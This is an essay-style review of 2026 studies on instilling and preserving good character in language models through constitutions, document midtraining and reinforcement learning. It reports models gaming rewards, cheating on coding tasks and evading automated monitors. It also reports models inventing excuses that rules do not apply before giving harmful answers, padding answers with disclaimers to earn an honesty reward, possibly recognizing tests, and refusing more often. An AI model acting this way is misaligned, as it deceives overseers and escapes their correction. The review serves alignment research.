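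Li and colleagues then compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the rules and one that divided them into many subrules. Both longer versions improved conduct, but explanations were better at stopping models from reinterpreting their rules to justify harm. One model did this 20 percent of the time with the bare list, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations.

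Transfer was weaker in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). Its models chose ships for trading voyages under an invented charter of seven rules. They trained on documents about all seven rules, then on examples demonstrating only five. One model followed the other two rules 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model never trained on the charter documents. For another model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. Training on descriptions of a rule evidently helps, but much less than training on demonstrations of it.

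Describing a disposition works better than demonstrating it for some models but not for others. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models to be cautious with money without refusing plainly good bets. When the researchers changed how they presented the choices, two of the four models did better after learning from a description of a cautious character than after learning from worked answers. The other two did no better or somewhat worse.

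In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5 percent of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. This model scored higher than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 tests that differed from the training, and its average across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. A model rewarded for good conduct only in conversations about health improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health.

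The team also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of good conduct. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding good conduct had improved results on seven of them. Since the conversations were the same, the difference came from the reward. The 2022 federal trial could not separate the effect of rewards from that of lessons in this way.

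The model did better on 19 of 20 tests even when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered, so its higher refusal rate (24 percent, compared with 13) probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. It is also unlikely that the model improved only because it learned to recognize tests and behave well on them, since it did better on 14 of 16 tests based on conversations with real users. But the average improvement on those tests was only 3.6 points, so test recognition could still explain some of the difference.

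### Maintenance through further training

The best test of whether a model's trained character lasts is to train the model again. Kutasov and colleagues trained a small Claude model on documents about the constitution, then put it through reinforcement learning alongside a version that hadn't been trained on them. The first model kept its advantage to the end. But the later training also rewarded harmless conduct, much as a school might replace one program with another and keep giving out points. The result shows that the two kinds of training work well together, but not that good conduct lasts without continued rewards.

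De la Fuente and Conmy took two models that Li and colleagues had released and trained both on general questions unrelated to character. At its worst point, the model that had learned good conduct from examples alone had lost 88 percent of its improvement. The one that had trained on documents first lost 39 percent. They ran each test only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large. Ordinary training was enough to cause these losses, without any rewards for misconduct or arguments against the earlier lessons.

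How much trained traits wear away seems to depend on what the later training covers. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a small model that had trained on material about compassion for animals and scored 60 percent on a test of it. After training on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, its score fell to 36 percent. After the same amount of training on computer code instead, it scored 65 percent, not distinguishable from the starting level. The test had only 30 questions in English, but helpfulness training also did more damage than coding when the researchers used other data and reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that helpfulness examples, unlike code, teach a model new ways to answer the kinds of question on which it might have shown compassion.

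Training on an unrelated subject can still weaken a model's values, though. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), training on chemistry lessons did so in every model tested, but values remained strongest in the models whose character training had begun at the very start of pretraining. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples with 60,000 chemistry examples largely restored the values of all the models. Developers can easily repeat old lessons, but a trait that needs regular refreshing is less stable than the firm character Aristotle described.

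Studies have produced conflicting results on the benefits of starting early. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AIs to a model's pretraining text, of which they made up about 1 percent. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose misconduct 9 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a model trained without those documents. After both models went through the same later training, the rates were 9 and 34 percent.

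OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less successful attempt with the same collection of documents. The researchers added them after pretraining, to a model similar to one of the company's commercial products, and then trained it in reasoning. The documents still had some effect on answers to multiple-choice questions like those they were based on. In realistic conversations and tasks, however, models trained on stories of good AIs behaved about as well as models trained on stories of bad ones. This may be because the documents were added later, or because the heavier reasoning training outweighed their effect.

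Baines and colleagues found that a small share of bad examples can undo the earlier training. They used training examples in which the cheapest ship was always the one the charter required, so a model could learn either to obey the charter or to save money. A model that had first trained on documents about the charter obeyed it 90 percent of the time when obedience cost more. The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 percent) changed to favor the cheaper ship over the charter, and the model obeyed the charter 13 percent of the time.

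In conversation, the two models were nearly indistinguishable. Both could describe the charter, and their answers supported it about equally. But the model without the bad examples followed the charter almost regardless of how much it had to give up, while the other abandoned it more often as the sacrifice grew. An evaluator who only asked the models about their values would have missed this difference.

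Using a fictional charter made the experiment clean, but it may also have made the rule easier to undo. A model's pretraining data contains many reasons not to lie but none to obey an invented shipping code, so 164 bad examples might weaken honesty less than they weakened obedience to the charter.

### When later training rewards misconduct

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied opposing training, which rewards behavior contrary to character training. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can modify. Its new constitution required it to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America and prefer certain cheeses. The researchers included the last two rules because the original model had no such preferences, so it was easy to see whether it had learned them. They taught the constitution with documents, examples and rewards,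 then rewarded the model for giving harmful answers to certain requests.

Halfway through this training, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60 percent of such requests, compared with 82 percent for the original model after the same training. By the end the rates were about equal. When the researchers continued to reward the models for following the constitution on other questions, the rate still reached 65 percent. Character training had delayed the rise in harmful answers, but the rule against harm does not seem to have caused the delay, which was about as long for a model whose constitution left that rule out.

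These models write out their reasoning before they answer. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules did not apply, for example because a weapon was only a small one. The original model did this in 34 percent of its harmful answers and often gave no justification at all. The character-trained models clearly still remembered their rules, but they had lost most of the conduct those rules called for, and reminding them of the constitution did not bring back their refusals. The one advantage is that a monitor can look for this kind of excuse.

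The researchers also gave models coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The character-trained models learned to cheat too, and on one set of tasks automated monitors caught fewer of their cheats than of the original model's. But on written tasks unlike the coding ones, they still cheated about half as often as the original model. Training on harmful answers made the original model lie more but barely increased lying in the character-trained models. The preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted, while the one for America often faded, even when the later training did not oppose it.

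The damage was therefore greatest where training rewarded misconduct, roughly as Hartshorne and May's doctrine of specificity would predict. The test was also severe, since every coding task allowed cheating and few developers would deliberately reward harmful answers. Khursheed and colleagues studied one small model and gave each constitution a single round of character training, so larger models might retain their trained character better.

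Jagadeesh and colleagues had more encouraging results with a milder test, in which models learned to imitate bad medical advice. The model rewarded for good traits got worse at medicine, as intended, but its scores on three broader tests of conduct fell by 0.07 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a comparison model's fell by 0.27 to 0.46. But the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, so a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might have given the same protection.

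### Why reasons helped in one study and not another

Khursheed and colleagues wrote three versions of their constitution. One gave no reasons for its rules, one required obedience because the constitution said so, and one derived the other rules from American interests. All three produced about the same amount of harmful conduct and the same kinds of excuse. Kutasov and colleagues had found that examples with ethical reasoning worked far better than examples without it, so the two results need reconciling.

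The studies differ most obviously in what came after the character training. Kutasov and colleagues measured conduct in new situations where nobody had rewarded the model for misbehaving. A reason can help there, because the model can use it to decide what to do when no rule quite fits. It may be of little use against thousands of rewards for doing the opposite. In Deci and colleagues' 1994 experiment, no reward worked against the explanations, since nobody was paying people to quit the dull task. Kutasov and colleagues doubted that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages it.

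This can't be the whole explanation, because the three constitutions also made little difference before the opposing training began. The quality of the reasons probably matters too. The constitution that gave reasons told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. This treats decency as a means to national advantage, so it gives a model no reason to refuse if a harmful answer seems unlikely to hurt America. Similarly, a teacher who tells Mina to share because it improves the school's reputation gives her a weak reason. The advice conversations, by contrast, explained what was wrong with particular acts.

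The two teams also presented the reasons differently, one in a constitution and the other by having the model practice reasoning through a series of dilemmas. Choosing between these explanations would require putting models trained on good moral reasons, bad ones and none at all through the same opposing training, which nobody has yet done.

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained models on a repeated game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. Some models earned a bonus for moral choices, and others for reasoning that a second model judged to be moral. Singh then gave them dilemmas with and without a prompt that pressed them to abandon their ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less ethical, the prompt raised the largest untrained model's score by 0.16, but raised the scores of both morally rewarded versions by only 0.03. A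 version rewarded only for points in the game did hardly better than the untrained one, so the improvement came from the moral part of the reward.

Rewarding the reasoning therefore worked only as well as rewarding the choice. Both methods made the models harder to talk out of good conduct, but also lowered their accuracy on a standard test of ethical judgment from 78 to 66.5 percent. Singh also suspects that small models rewarded for moral reasoning learn to produce moral language without changing their behavior.

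### Good conduct and what lies behind it

If a model admits a mistake in its own work when nobody has asked, it may value honesty, have learned a broad rule about admitting mistakes, or be acting out the sort of AI that its training documents described. All three would look the same in a test of this behavior and in many other tests. According to *CheatBench* (2026), Anthropic had to roll back a training run after agents learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Those disclaimers were clumsy enough to notice, but a better imitation of honesty might go undetected.

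*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) shows how much good test results can miss. Earlier research found that models that learn to cheat on coding tasks often start to misbehave in other ways too, apparently because they associate cheating with being bad. Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case can prevent the wider misconduct. Jose and Stastny tried to instill that view beforehand, with about 56,000 documents explaining that cheating helps developers find faults in their tests.

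The model seemed convinced of the view, which it expressed when asked, applied to related questions and defended in debate. It also approved of its own cheating. If it had really absorbed the view, it should have been able to learn to cheat without misbehaving elsewhere. Instead, it behaved worse than models that had never trained on the documents, a problem that only further training revealed. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents had strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct that they were meant to break.

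Even a model's statements about its own values are hard to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI was not named Claude. Some of the good conduct seems to have belonged to a character that the model could stop playing.

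How long a trait lasts also doesn't reliably show whether it is a virtue. In the opposing training by Khursheed and colleagues, a taste for certain cheeses, which is not a virtue, lasted better than the refusal to help with harm. A trait may survive because the model values something for its own sake, or only because later training did not address it.

Looking inside a model may eventually help. Singh found that adding a single pattern of internal activity to the largest model reproduced 83 percent of the average protection that moral training had given it. This result shows roughly where some of the change took place, but not whether the pattern represents concern for other people or a habit of ignoring prompts that sound like trouble.
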